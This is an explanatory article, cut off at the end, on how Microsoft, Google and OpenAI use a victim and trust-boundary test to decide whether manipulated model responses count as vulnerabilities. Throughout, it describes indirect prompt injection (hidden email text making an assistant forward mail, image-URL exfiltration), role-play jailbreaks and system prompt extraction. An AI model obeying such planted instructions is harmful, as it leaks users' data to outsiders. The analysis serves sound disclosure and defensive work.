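# The victim and trust-boundary test: how AI vendors separate security vulnerabilities from self-jailbreaks

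## What is the test, and what is it meant to separate?

The victim and trust-boundary test is a rule that many AI vendors use, each in its own wording, to decide whether a manipulated model response is a security vulnerability. A response counts if it harms someone other than the attacker, or if it lets someone cross a limit on what they may access or do. It usually does not count if a user has only talked a chatbot out of its rules in their own session. Vendors give a vulnerability a severity rating and assign an engineer to fix it, and they may reward its finder under a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outside researchers who report flaws. They usually send other misbehaviour to product feedback or to the people who handle harmful content.

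Suppose an AI assistant reads and sends email for an office worker. One researcher reports that the worker can get it to write a page of abuse, which its rules forbid, by telling it to play a character who has no rules. The page appears on the worker's own screen. Another researcher reports that a stranger can send the worker an email with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background. When the worker asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and sends recent messages to the stranger. The model broke its rules in both cases, but under the test only the mail leak is a security vulnerability.

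Leaks of this kind have happened in real products. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which an email carried instructions into a working assistant without the recipient clicking anything. The research group Aim Labs found the attack in January 2025 and disclosed it to Microsoft. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains one way the data can get out. The hidden text instructs the model to add an image to its answer, using a web address that points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data in encoded form. When the user's browser requests the image to display it, the request sends the data to that server.

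### The rule and its terms

The *prompter* submits the input to the model, and the *author of the instruction* writes the text that the model obeys. The worker who asked for the page of abuse was both. When the mail leaked, the worker was still the prompter, but the stranger had written the instruction.

The test has two conditions, and a finding counts as a security vulnerability if it meets either one. The *victim condition* is met if the attack harms someone other than the attacker. The *boundary condition* is met if someone gains access or power that nobody granted them.

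The leaked mail meets both conditions and the page of abuse meets neither. Some cases meet only one, which is enough because the test joins the conditions with "or". If the worker persuades the assistant to open a payroll folder that the company keeps closed to staff, and looks up only their own salary, it is hard to name a victim, but the worker has crossed a limit. If a stranger's email makes the assistant crash every time it opens the inbox, the worker has lost a tool, even though the stranger has gained access to nothing.

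The limit in the boundary condition is a *trust boundary*, a line in a system where software must check the data or requests that cross it because the two sides have different rights or deserve different degrees of trust. One such boundary separates one user's mailbox from another's. Another separates text that the worker typed from text that arrived from outside, although language models are bad at enforcing it.

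A *jailbreak* is input that makes a model produce what its rules forbid. *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* (Vanessa Ho, 2024) traces the word to smartphone owners who broke their phones out of the manufacturer's "jail" of restrictions. A *self-jailbreak* is a jailbreak whose direct effects stay in the prompter's own session. In *direct prompt injection*, the prompter types instructions to override the application's. The application's instructions usually sit in a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

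Writers define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's main user. Simon Willison objects to this sort of grouping in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He coined "prompt injection" to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, and considers jailbreaking a different issue.

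The test's result depends on what an attack achieves, so the dispute matters less than it might seem. A direct injection can satisfy the boundary condition. In one of NIST's examples, a user manipulates an agent's tool calls to run their own database commands on the system behind it. An indirect injection can fail the whole test. Microsoft notes that any text given to a model is meant to influence its output, and considers an injection a vulnerability only when that influence has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

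### The confused deputy

The stranger in the mail case exploited *delegated authority*, the access and powers that an assistant uses on someone's behalf. The stranger cannot open the worker's mailbox, but the assistant can, because the worker gave it access. The hidden line gets the assistant to use that access for the stranger instead of the worker.

Computer scientists had a name for this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the operating system gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Customers who ran the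 compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records, and they were lost.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Customers had good reason to choose where their output went, and a check for that one file name would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's position, in which it "serves two masters". It drew some of its authority from the customer and some from its licence, and it could not mark which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer with no right to the billing records cannot direct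 the compiler to write to them.

A confused deputy is harder to fix when it is a language model than when it is a compiler. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no separate channels for instructions and data, only one run of text from which it predicts what comes next. An ordinary confused deputy can be properly fixed, as Hardy's was, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused one can do. One such limit, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, the stranger's email could still fool the mail assistant, but the assistant could not send anything out while reading it.

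The culprit in Hardy's case was the person who ran the compiler, the equivalent of an assistant's prompter. That person misused authority belonging to the company that had installed the compiler. In the mail case, an outsider used authority that the prompter had lent to the assistant. Both cases satisfy the boundary condition, so the test cannot automatically excuse everything prompters do directly to an assistant. The result has to depend on whose authority the assistant was using when it obeyed.

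### Two precedents in ordinary software

Security teams were rejecting reports of self-inflicted attacks long before chatbots. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser as if a trusted website had sent it, and the script can then steal the tokens that keep that person logged in. In self-XSS, the script runs only in the browser of the person who planted it. In the classic example, from the security firm NetSPI's *Weaponizing self-xss*, a user types a script into the name field of their own profile. The script runs whenever the profile page loads, but only that user can see the page. If the site showed that name to other people, the user could exploit the same flaw to attack them.

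Google's *Do-it-yourself XSS* warns researchers that the company will not file a bug if they have merely injected code into a page through their own browser's developer tools, since browsers let anybody do that. It asks them to list the steps by which an attacker would get at another user's data. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) also places self-XSS out of scope. (A finding is *in scope* when a program accepts it as a kind of finding it will handle, though a bounty may require more.)

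The precedent doesn't fit perfectly, because the case both companies discuss has a victim, someone an attacker has persuaded to paste hostile code into their own browser. Google rejects such reports because no web application could prevent the attack, and Microsoft rejects them because the attack depends on deliberate acts by the user. The exclusion therefore depends partly on what a vendor can reasonably defend against. It is unclear how this reasoning applies to AI assistants, whose users often paste in prompts that someone else wrote.

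The boundary condition has its own precedent in the *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018 and revised as recently as May 2026. By default, Microsoft issues a security update or guidance only if a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. The criteria define a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, which is nearly the same as the definition of a trust boundary given above. Microsoft names ten such boundaries for Windows. One is the user boundary, which prevents users from reading or tampering with another user's data without authorization. If the mail assistant were a Windows program and the stranger another user of the same computer, the leak would clearly violate this boundary.

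Microsoft also lists things that it does not treat as security boundaries. One is the separation between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Administrators already control the device's security. They can switch off its protections and uninstall its updates, so breaking into the kernel gives them little that they didn't already have.

Windows also has protections that Microsoft calls defense-in-depth features, such as the User Account Control prompt, which asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes. These features have known limits, and by default Microsoft does not issue an update when someone finds a way past one, reasoning that an attacker would still need a flaw in a real boundary or some additional technique to do damage. A model's trained refusals resemble these features fairly closely. They make forbidden output harder to get, but getting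 past them does not by itself give the prompter access to anyone else's data. The analogy is weaker where the refusal is the only thing keeping the prompter from dangerous information.

### The case for drawing the line there

The administrator example shows the main argument for the test: people who jailbreak their own assistant gain no power they didn't already have. The office worker could have typed the page of abuse into a blank document. If the assistant runs with the worker's own permissions, no prompt can make it open a file that the worker could not have opened. In *Architecting secure Generative AI*, Roee Oz advises developers to have the application use the user's own identity when it accesses sensitive data, so that a malicious user who jailbreaks it gains access to no new resources.

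That argument holds only if the assistant has no more access than the person typing. An assistant that runs on its own account with wider access is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The argument also applies better to files and accounts than to knowledge. A jailbreak may produce instructions that the prompter could never have written, and those could hurt people who have never used the product. NIST treats "misuse enablement" as a separate attacker's goal, alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. A vendor that applies the test has to deal with that danger in some other way.

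The test is also practical, because a researcher can demonstrate harm to another user and a vendor can rank it. Microsoft grades XSS by how sensitive the exposed data is and how much the victim has to do. An attack that steals session tokens without a click is Critical. If the victim has to do something first, it is normally Important, and a script on a public page that exposes nothing sensitive is Moderate or Low. Microsoft reports 265 XSS cases for the year to July 2025, 263 of them Important and two Critical, and $912,300 in bounties. In its severity table for AI systems, it similarly ranks prompt injection by whether the victim has to do something.

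Forbidden text is harder to grade because the damage it does depends on who reads it and what they do next. Vendors also can't expect to block jailbreaks one at a time, because there are, in David C's words, ["infinite ways to rephrase an attack"]. Jailbreaks are better known, but Ho considers indirect attacks more dangerous because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) states that Microsoft considers a manipulated response out of scope if it is shown only to the attacker. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (July 2024), Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, told researchers to look at what an injection lets an attacker do. If it can harm other users, the finding "must be reported" and is one Microsoft "will address immediately". If the AI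 only behaves "slightly differently", the first question is whether the finding meets the bar for a bounty.

The interview is now dated. When it took place, the AI bounty was nine months old and covered only Microsoft's Copilot products. Paverd described the focus on security issues as the position "at the moment", with a plan to think more broadly. Paverd also argued entirely from impact, and nobody raised the idea that prompters already hold the powers they use on themselves. The interview is therefore good evidence that Microsoft cared about harm to other users, but not that it had the administrator's case in mind.

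## What do Microsoft, Google and OpenAI write in their rules?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI will all pay an outsider who shows that a stranger's hidden text can take over someone else's assistant. Their standing public programs don't normally pay a user for prompting a chatbot to break its rules. The three companies word their policies differently, and the differences matter in cases less clear than these two.

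A vendor usually has a severity classification, which determines whether a finding is a vulnerability and how serious it is, and separate bounty terms, which determine whether the finder gets paid. A finding can qualify as a vulnerability without earning a bounty. Microsoft, for example, may fix a flaw and publicly credit the finder without paying anything.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has excluded responses shown only to the attacker since August 2023, when it first published a severity classification for AI systems. It then called the flaw "command injection" rather than "prompt injection" because it did not consider inserting text into a prompt a vulnerability in itself. Inserting irrelevant text did not count as command injection, but inserting an instruction that made the model perform a completely different task did. The severity rating was higher if other users saw the manipulated response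 or if it influenced decisions that affected them. Microsoft still wanted reports of responses that affected only the attacker, but as product feedback, like other bugs that do not affect security.

The current version, Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, returns to the usual name but still requires a security impact. Its ratings now mention the other user explicitly. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the victim has to take some part, such as by clicking. A further entry covers an attacker who can only influence the output. Microsoft applies the same scheme to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gets it wrong.

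The right rating for the mail leak is unclear. The worker did not click on anything the stranger sent, which points to Critical. But the attack took effect only when the worker asked for a summary, and Microsoft does not say whether an ordinary request to the assistant counts as interaction.

Both ratings require another user, so they do not cover the worker who looks up their own salary in the closed payroll folder. Microsoft has other rules for that. In 2023 it described the AI categories as an addition to its existing classification, which already covered problems like the theft of a model's weights from a badly configured storage account. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.) Microsoft also sets bounties for access-control and authentication failures separately from those for prompt injection. It seems to keep most of the boundary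 condition in its ordinary security rules and to use its AI rules mainly for the victim condition.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* uses these ratings for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, which is available on the web, Edge, Windows, phones, WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft launched the program in October 2023 and last revised its terms in April 2026. The terms list findings that "typically do not earn bounty awards", including prompt injections without "a security impact on users other than the attacker", attempts to leak the system prompt, cases where the model only appears to run code, and content issues, which are reported separately. Microsoft also excludes flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", which is similar to its reason for rejecting self-XSS.

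Awards in this program run from $250 to $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. Prompt injection falls under inference manipulation, for which the best reports earn $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if it is Important, $1,000 if it is Moderate and nothing if it is Low. Microsoft pays the same amounts for XSS, but up to $30,000 for conventional code injection, in which attackers get their own code to run. The gap between prompt injection and code injection may be smaller in practice, because a report that fits several types receives the highest award it qualifies for. A prompt injection that exposed another user's data might also count as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000.

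From February 17 to March 18, 2026, Microsoft ran a similar bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. It accepted only Critical and Important flaws and had the same exclusion for injections that affect nobody else. The exclusion is harder to apply in a workplace, because an employer can restrict its own staff's access to files. If a worker used a prompt to get into a restricted payroll folder, the exclusion would cover the injection because it had no obvious impact on another user. But the worker would also have bypassed an access control, a flaw for which Microsoft offered up to $20,000. Microsoft kept the right to decide, so a researcher in this position would have done well to report an access-control failure and mention the prompt only as the means.

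### Google

In October 2023, Google published criteria that excluded self-jailbreaks based on where the content was generated. It would not reward anyone for generating "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session". It would reward injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or assets, as well as injections into tools whose output is used to make decisions that directly affect victims.

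Most of the other criteria also required a victim. Google accepted reports of poisoned training data, or of hidden triggers planted in a model, only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. One exception, which is close to a pure boundary rule, required only that an adversary could reliably make a security control misclassify something and could abuse the result.

Google's rules also included a version of the argument that a self-jailbreak gives the prompter no new power. They excluded harmful uses of an AI product that are "already possible with other tools", such as getting the answer to a dangerous question when the answer is already online. On its own, this clause would allow a report about a dangerous answer that nobody could find elsewhere. The "own session" clause appears to exclude that report too, because it covers forbidden content whether or not it is new.

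These criteria used to belong to Google's abuse-reporting program. In October 2025, Google moved them into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* attributes the change to the importance of the field and links it to clearer rules on scope and rewards. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google security managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

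The new program has eight categories, which SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes. Several depend on a victim:

- attacks that change a victim's account or data, which Google calls rogue actions
- leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval
- lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, such as what an assistant remembers
- phishing through web code that an attacker plants on a Google-branded site and that other users then see

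Two more categories require only that an attacker cross a trust boundary, either by getting data out of resources they shouldn't be able to reach or by switching on server-side features without authorization. The last two categories are theft of a model's parameters and persistent denial of service. Google's AI rules therefore cover both parts of the test, the victim and the trust boundary, while Microsoft leaves much of the trust-boundary part to its general rules.

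Google pays more for attacks that have a victim. It pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product, a tier that includes Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product such as AI Studio. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier. According to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, phishing, model theft and context manipulation earn at most $5,000, and access-control bypasses earn less. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000.

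Press reports of the launch differed on whether prompt injection was in scope. SecurityWeek wrote that "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues are not in its scope". TechRadar listed prompt injections among the vulnerabilities the program covers. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* described two of Google's examples of bugs that qualify, and both are prompt injections. In one, indirectly injected text makes Google Home unlock a door. The other makes an assistant summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

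The confusion arises because "prompt injection" names a technique, while Google decides what to pay for by the result. If a user types an override into Gemini and gets forbidden text back, Google treats the text as a content issue and wants it reported through the product's feedback button. This familiar kind of direct injection is out of scope. Indirect injection is in scope when there is a victim. For example, if a stranger plants text that makes Gemini open a victim's front door, Google counts that as a rogue action and pays for the report.

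This summary is slightly too simple. If a user typed a prompt that switched on a server feature Google had not authorized them to use, the injection would be direct and have no victim, but it would still seem to fit one of the eight categories. An indirect injection that only made the assistant answer in rhyme would not seem to fit any of them.

Google's payments for AI flaws have been modest, and most of the money probably went to participants in one event. When Google announced the new program, it said it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products since 2023. According to its review of 2025, an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April produced over $400,000 in rewards. If the two totals count the same payments, that event accounts for nearly all the money, and reports submitted under the 2023 criteria outside the event had earned very little.

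In autumn 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty program after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google did not restrict its AI bounty program.

### OpenAI

OpenAI divides its rules between two programs. The older one is the Security Bug Bounty. Its original scope text, which TechTarget quoted in 2023, made issues with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service".

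This clause does not mention a victim or a boundary. OpenAI considers how the model's output affects the service rather than what the output says, and leaves "security impact" with its ordinary meaning in security. An injection that exposed another customer's conversations would qualify, and so presumably would one that let a user run commands on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said it left the rest out because model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs" of the sort that a bounty handles well.

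On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of risks of abuse and harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, an assistant that can browse and act for its user. To qualify, the attack must make the agent perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information, and it must work at least 50% of the time.

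OpenAI also accepts reports that one of its agents takes disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does anything else that could plausibly cause material harm. The program excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers. Its examples of worthless reports are those showing that a model uses rude language or returns information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix. The requirement for a specific fix is similar to OpenAI's 2023 objection.

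Microsoft would rate the mail leak Critical or Important, while OpenAI accepts the same kind of attack in a program for issues that don't have to be vulnerabilities. OpenAI's choice seems to contradict the test, since a hijacked agent has a victim.

The contradiction is mostly in the labels. OpenAI accepts reports of a stranger's attack on someone else's agent and rejects reports of a user's own jailbreak, as the test would. The phrase "even if" also leaves open that some of these findings are vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's staff may move a report from one program to the other. OpenAI directs researchers to the Security Bug Bounty for issues that let users reach features, data or functions "beyond authorized permissions". It therefore applies the victim condition mostly in the safety program and the boundary condition mostly in the security program.

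The split is unclear when a finding meets both conditions, as the mail leak does. The more specific clause, which covers third-party injection, suggests that such a finding belongs in the safety program.

Whether OpenAI files a report under safety or security affects how much the researcher can earn. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the safety program's top reward as $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible issue submitted with clear suggested fixes. OpenAI raised its security awards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported base payments of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. If the safety maximum has not changed since March, a researcher could earn at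 least four times as much for a critical flaw filed under security.

OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold fits attacks on agents poorly. Language models don't respond identically every time, so a vendor has good reason to ask for an attack that its engineers can repeat. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If a hidden instruction works one time in ten and reaches a thousand workers' assistants, it will hijack about a hundred of those assistants, yet the attack would fail OpenAI's threshold. Microsoft requires a bounty report to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but sets no percentage.

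### The clauses side by side

| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must suffer harm | Another user, for a prompt injection to rate Critical or Important and normally to earn a bounty | A victim, in the best-paid categories | A victim whose agent the attacker hijacks (safety program) |
| Which boundary counts | Access control and authentication, mostly under general security rules | Resources the attacker should not reach, and server features they have no authorization to use | Features, data or functions beyond a user's permissions (security program) |
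| What the vendor excludes | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, and content issues | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content issues | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Losses of the vendor's own that count | Stolen models | Stolen models | Leaked reasoning and other proprietary information, evaded bans |
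| Top award | $8,000 for inference manipulation, $30,000 for any flaw in Copilot | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | $7,500 for safety; $30,000 for critical security flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses |

Google would pay up to $15,000 for the mail leak, as theft of sensitive data in a core Workspace application. Microsoft would pay up to $8,000 for it as inference manipulation in Copilot, or possibly up to $12,000 as information disclosure. OpenAI would pay up to $7,500.

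The ranking of rewards changes when someone crosses an access limit but there is no other victim, as with the payroll folder. OpenAI's security program pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw, and Microsoft pays up to $20,000 for improper access control, while Google's maximum for an access-control bypass is below $5,000. A worker who saw only their own salary would get far less than these maximums. Google offers the most for harm to a victim, and the other two offer more for a breach of access rules than for a manipulated model.

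### When the vendor is the one harmed

All three companies accept some findings that harm no other user, and the clearest example is model theft. An attacker can sometimes build a working copy of a model by sending it many requests and studying the answers, without breaking into anything. Microsoft rates this Critical if the model is confidential. Google's 2023 criteria covered it only if the attacker extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model.

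OpenAI's safety program also accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, the intermediate work a model produces before its answer. It accepts reports of ways to evade a suspension or ban, bypass controls on automated use, or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account.

Microsoft's bounty terms don't count the vendor as a victim, because they refer to "users other than the attacker". Counting the vendor would fit these rules into the victim condition, since a company that loses a valuable model is harmed. But it would also give nearly every self-jailbreak a victim, because a screenshot of a chatbot's abusive answer can embarrass the vendor.

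The boundary condition fits better. A customer who pays to ask a model questions may read its answers but may not copy the model. Microsoft's ratings follow this logic. It rates copying a model only Low if the weights are already public, even though the attacker does the same thing as when copying a private model. A banned user who returns under a new account also crosses a boundary, because the vendor has withdrawn their access. But OpenAI puts ban evasion in its safety program and other permission failures in its security program, and it does not explain how it separates the two.

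Leaked text is the hardest case to explain by either condition. A user who gets a model to reveal its hidden reasoning sees the result in their own session, just as the office worker saw the page of abuse, but OpenAI regards that reasoning as its own secret. Vendors disagree about which hidden text to protect. Microsoft listed system prompt extraction among its new vulnerability types in 2023, but now says it does not consider this a vulnerability. Google's 2023 criteria accepted extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. A user could try the same trick on three assistants and cross a boundary in only one, because each vendor decides what to show users.

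### How typical are the three?

Most AI vendors publish much less than these companies do. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies from nine AI product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in a directory of security contact files, on the main bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on its website. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty program, and about 16% accepted reports without paying for them.

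Only 48 companies, 18% of the total, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the relevant text from these policies into 422 passages and sorted the passages by theme. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 to check that they agreed, and they did so closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then counted how often policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

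| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

No policy excluded failures of data access or authorization, the clearest trust-boundary violations. Nearly every policy that mentioned model extraction accepted it, so Microsoft and Google are typical in protecting their own models. Jailbreaks were out of scope in 8 of the 11 policies that addressed them. Piao and colleagues observe that vendors most readily accept AI flaws they describe by the security goal violated, and more often reject those they describe by a popular name or by effects on readers.

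The study's percentages need care because they are based on small numbers. Its 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection represents 10 of the 14 policies that took a position and excludes the other 250 companies. The count also combines direct and indirect injection, the distinction that caused the confusion over Google's program. Piao and colleagues did not record whether each policy required harm to someone other than the attacker, so their figures support the boundary condition as an industry norm more directly than the victim condition.

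Vendors' reasons for exclusions help a little with the second question. The most common was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight instances), followed by expected model behavior (seven), results that engineers could not reproduce (five), low risk (four) and the impossibility of a patch (two). Google gave two reasons for rejecting jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and full mitigation may be infeasible. Only the first concerns victims. The second would also justify rejecting indirect injection, which no one can fully prevent either, but Google pays for reports of it.

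Thirty-three bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw. OpenAI's lower maximum payment for safety findings would put it in the minority that paid less, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI does not present those findings as vulnerabilities.

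Vendors have also changed their rules often. A study of archived copies and changelogs found 205 changes to AI-related terms at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025, with Microsoft making the most. The study ended before Google opened its dedicated program and OpenAI began paying for safety findings, so its counts are out of date.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and failures and limitations of the systems another 25%, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws such as data leaks and stolen models. The mismatch is real, but its size is uncertain because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favors visible mistakes over flaws that a vendor fixes quietly.

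A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, had no AI terms in its policy when Piao and colleagues read it, yet the company had fixed a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run code on a user's machine. Gartner's lists also leave out most of the smaller businesses that put another company's model behind a chatbot on their own website. A preliminary look by Piao and colleagues suggested that these businesses had not yet written any rules for AI flaws.

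## How is a report sorted, and who counts as the prompter?

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI list the kinds of finding they accept and reject, but whoever reads a report still has to work out which entry it fits. Five questions, asked in this order, are enough for most reports:

1. Who wrote the instruction that the model obeyed?
2. Who submitted it to the model?
3. Whose authority carried out the action?
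4. Who lost something?
5. Which documented limit did someone cross?

The questions about loss and limits cover the test's two conditions. The other three come first because the victim condition requires harm to someone other than the attacker, so a reviewer must first know who the attacker is. In the mail leak, the worker who lost the messages had also just typed a request to the assistant. A reviewer who considered only the loss might conclude that the worker had caused the problem.

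An assistant may act with the prompter's permissions, with those of an account the operator set up for it, or with the vendor's access to its own systems. OpenAI's safety program is described as covering products that act for the user or "access data as the user", so those products usually act with the user's authority. When an assistant uses authority that the prompter lacks, the prompter may be in the position of Hardy's Tymshare customer.

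The limit has to be documented so that a reviewer can check a report against it. For example, a folder has a list of people who may open it, and a vendor can state who may use a product. A researcher's sense that the assistant went too far is much harder to verify.

### Six reports about one assistant

Suppose that a vendor sells the office worker's mail assistant to many companies and receives six reports about it. The five questions have these answers:

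| What happened | Author of the instruction | Prompter | Authority used | Who lost something | Limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrote a page of abuse in the worker's own chat | Worker | Worker | Worker's | Nobody | None, only a content rule |
| It revealed its system prompt | Worker | Worker | Vendor's | The vendor, if the text was secret | Depends on the vendor |
| It revealed another customer's data | Worker | Worker | Vendor's | The other customer | The separation between customers |
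| A stranger's email made it forward the worker's mail | Stranger | Worker | Worker's | Worker | The stranger has no right to the mailbox |
| A link filled in a prompt that made it forward the mail | Stranger | Worker | Worker's | Worker | The stranger has no right to the mailbox |
| Text that a stranger persuaded the worker to paste made it forward the mail | Stranger | Worker | Worker's | Worker | The stranger has no right to the mailbox |

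The answers for the email, the link and the pasted text are identical. Those reports differ only in what the worker did to bring the stranger's text to the model, which was to ask for a summary, click a link, or copy and paste. The vendors' rules do not treat them identically, though, and these are the likely results:

| What happened | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of abuse | Content issue | Out of scope | Out of scope |
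| System prompt | Not in scope | In scope in 2023 if it held sensitive information | Open |
| Another customer's data | Critical or Important if confidential | In scope | In scope (security program) |
| Stranger's email | Probably Critical | In scope | In scope (safety program) if reproducible |
| Link | Important by the table, but Critical in a real case | Probably in scope | Probably in scope |
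| Pasted text | Open | Open | Open |

Only the page of abuse gets the same clear answer from every vendor. Whether extracting the system prompt counts can depend on what the prompt contains. If a developer had left a database password in it, Microsoft would still not count the extraction, although a researcher could presumably report a working password as an ordinary flaw. The extraction would have qualified under the criteria in Google (2023). SecurityWeek's list of categories for Google's current program does not mention system prompts, but a leaked password could count as sensitive information. OpenAI accepts reports of exposure of its "proprietary information" but does not say whether its system prompts qualify. A prompt written by another business that uses OpenAI's model would fit that wording poorly, since the information would not be OpenAI's.

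An attack in the prompter's own session can still be a vulnerability, as the report about another customer's data shows. The worker wrote the instruction, submitted it and read the answer, but the answer contained someone else's information. Two Microsoft entries might apply. If the assistant took the data from the other customer's mailbox, the case looks like a Critical prompt injection. If it repeated what the other customer had typed to the model, Microsoft calls this input extraction and rates it Important for confidential text and Low for general or public text.

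The researcher would also have to show that the data was real, because models can generate plausible but fake emails. Microsoft counts input extraction only if an attacker could recover the text with enough confidence. Google put hallucinations out of scope in 2023.

With the link, it is mainly unclear how much the click matters. Under Microsoft's table, it would make the theft Important instead of Critical. Google's program covers leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, and a worker who clicks a link to read an article has hardly approved sending out their mail. Google may be stricter about attacks that plant something in an assistant's memory. According to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, that category covers lasting manipulation "without significant user interaction", and a single click may or may not count as significant. OpenAI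 requires "attacker text" that hijacks a victim's agent. A stranger's prompt inside a link seems to qualify, but OpenAI does not mention links.

Pasting is harder to classify because the victim does more and has a better chance to notice the attack. Microsoft's bounty exclusion for "extensive or unlikely user actions" might apply. People who use assistants commonly copy prompts from the web, so Microsoft could hardly call the action unlikely, but it could still call it extensive. Under its general severity rules for server software, Microsoft may lower a flaw that compromises the server from Critical to Important if the attack needs user interaction. A pasted prompt treated the same way would drop one severity level but remain a vulnerability, whereas one treated like self-XSS would not count as a vulnerability at all.

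Google's approval condition doesn't settle the matter either. A worker who pastes a visible line telling the assistant to forward the inbox has arguably approved the forwarding, even if a stranger talked them into it. If that line sits in the middle of three pages of pasted formatting advice, the worker hasn't approved the forwarding in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's phrase "attacker text" could cover both cases, since OpenAI doesn't specify how the text must reach the agent.

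### When the victim is the prompter

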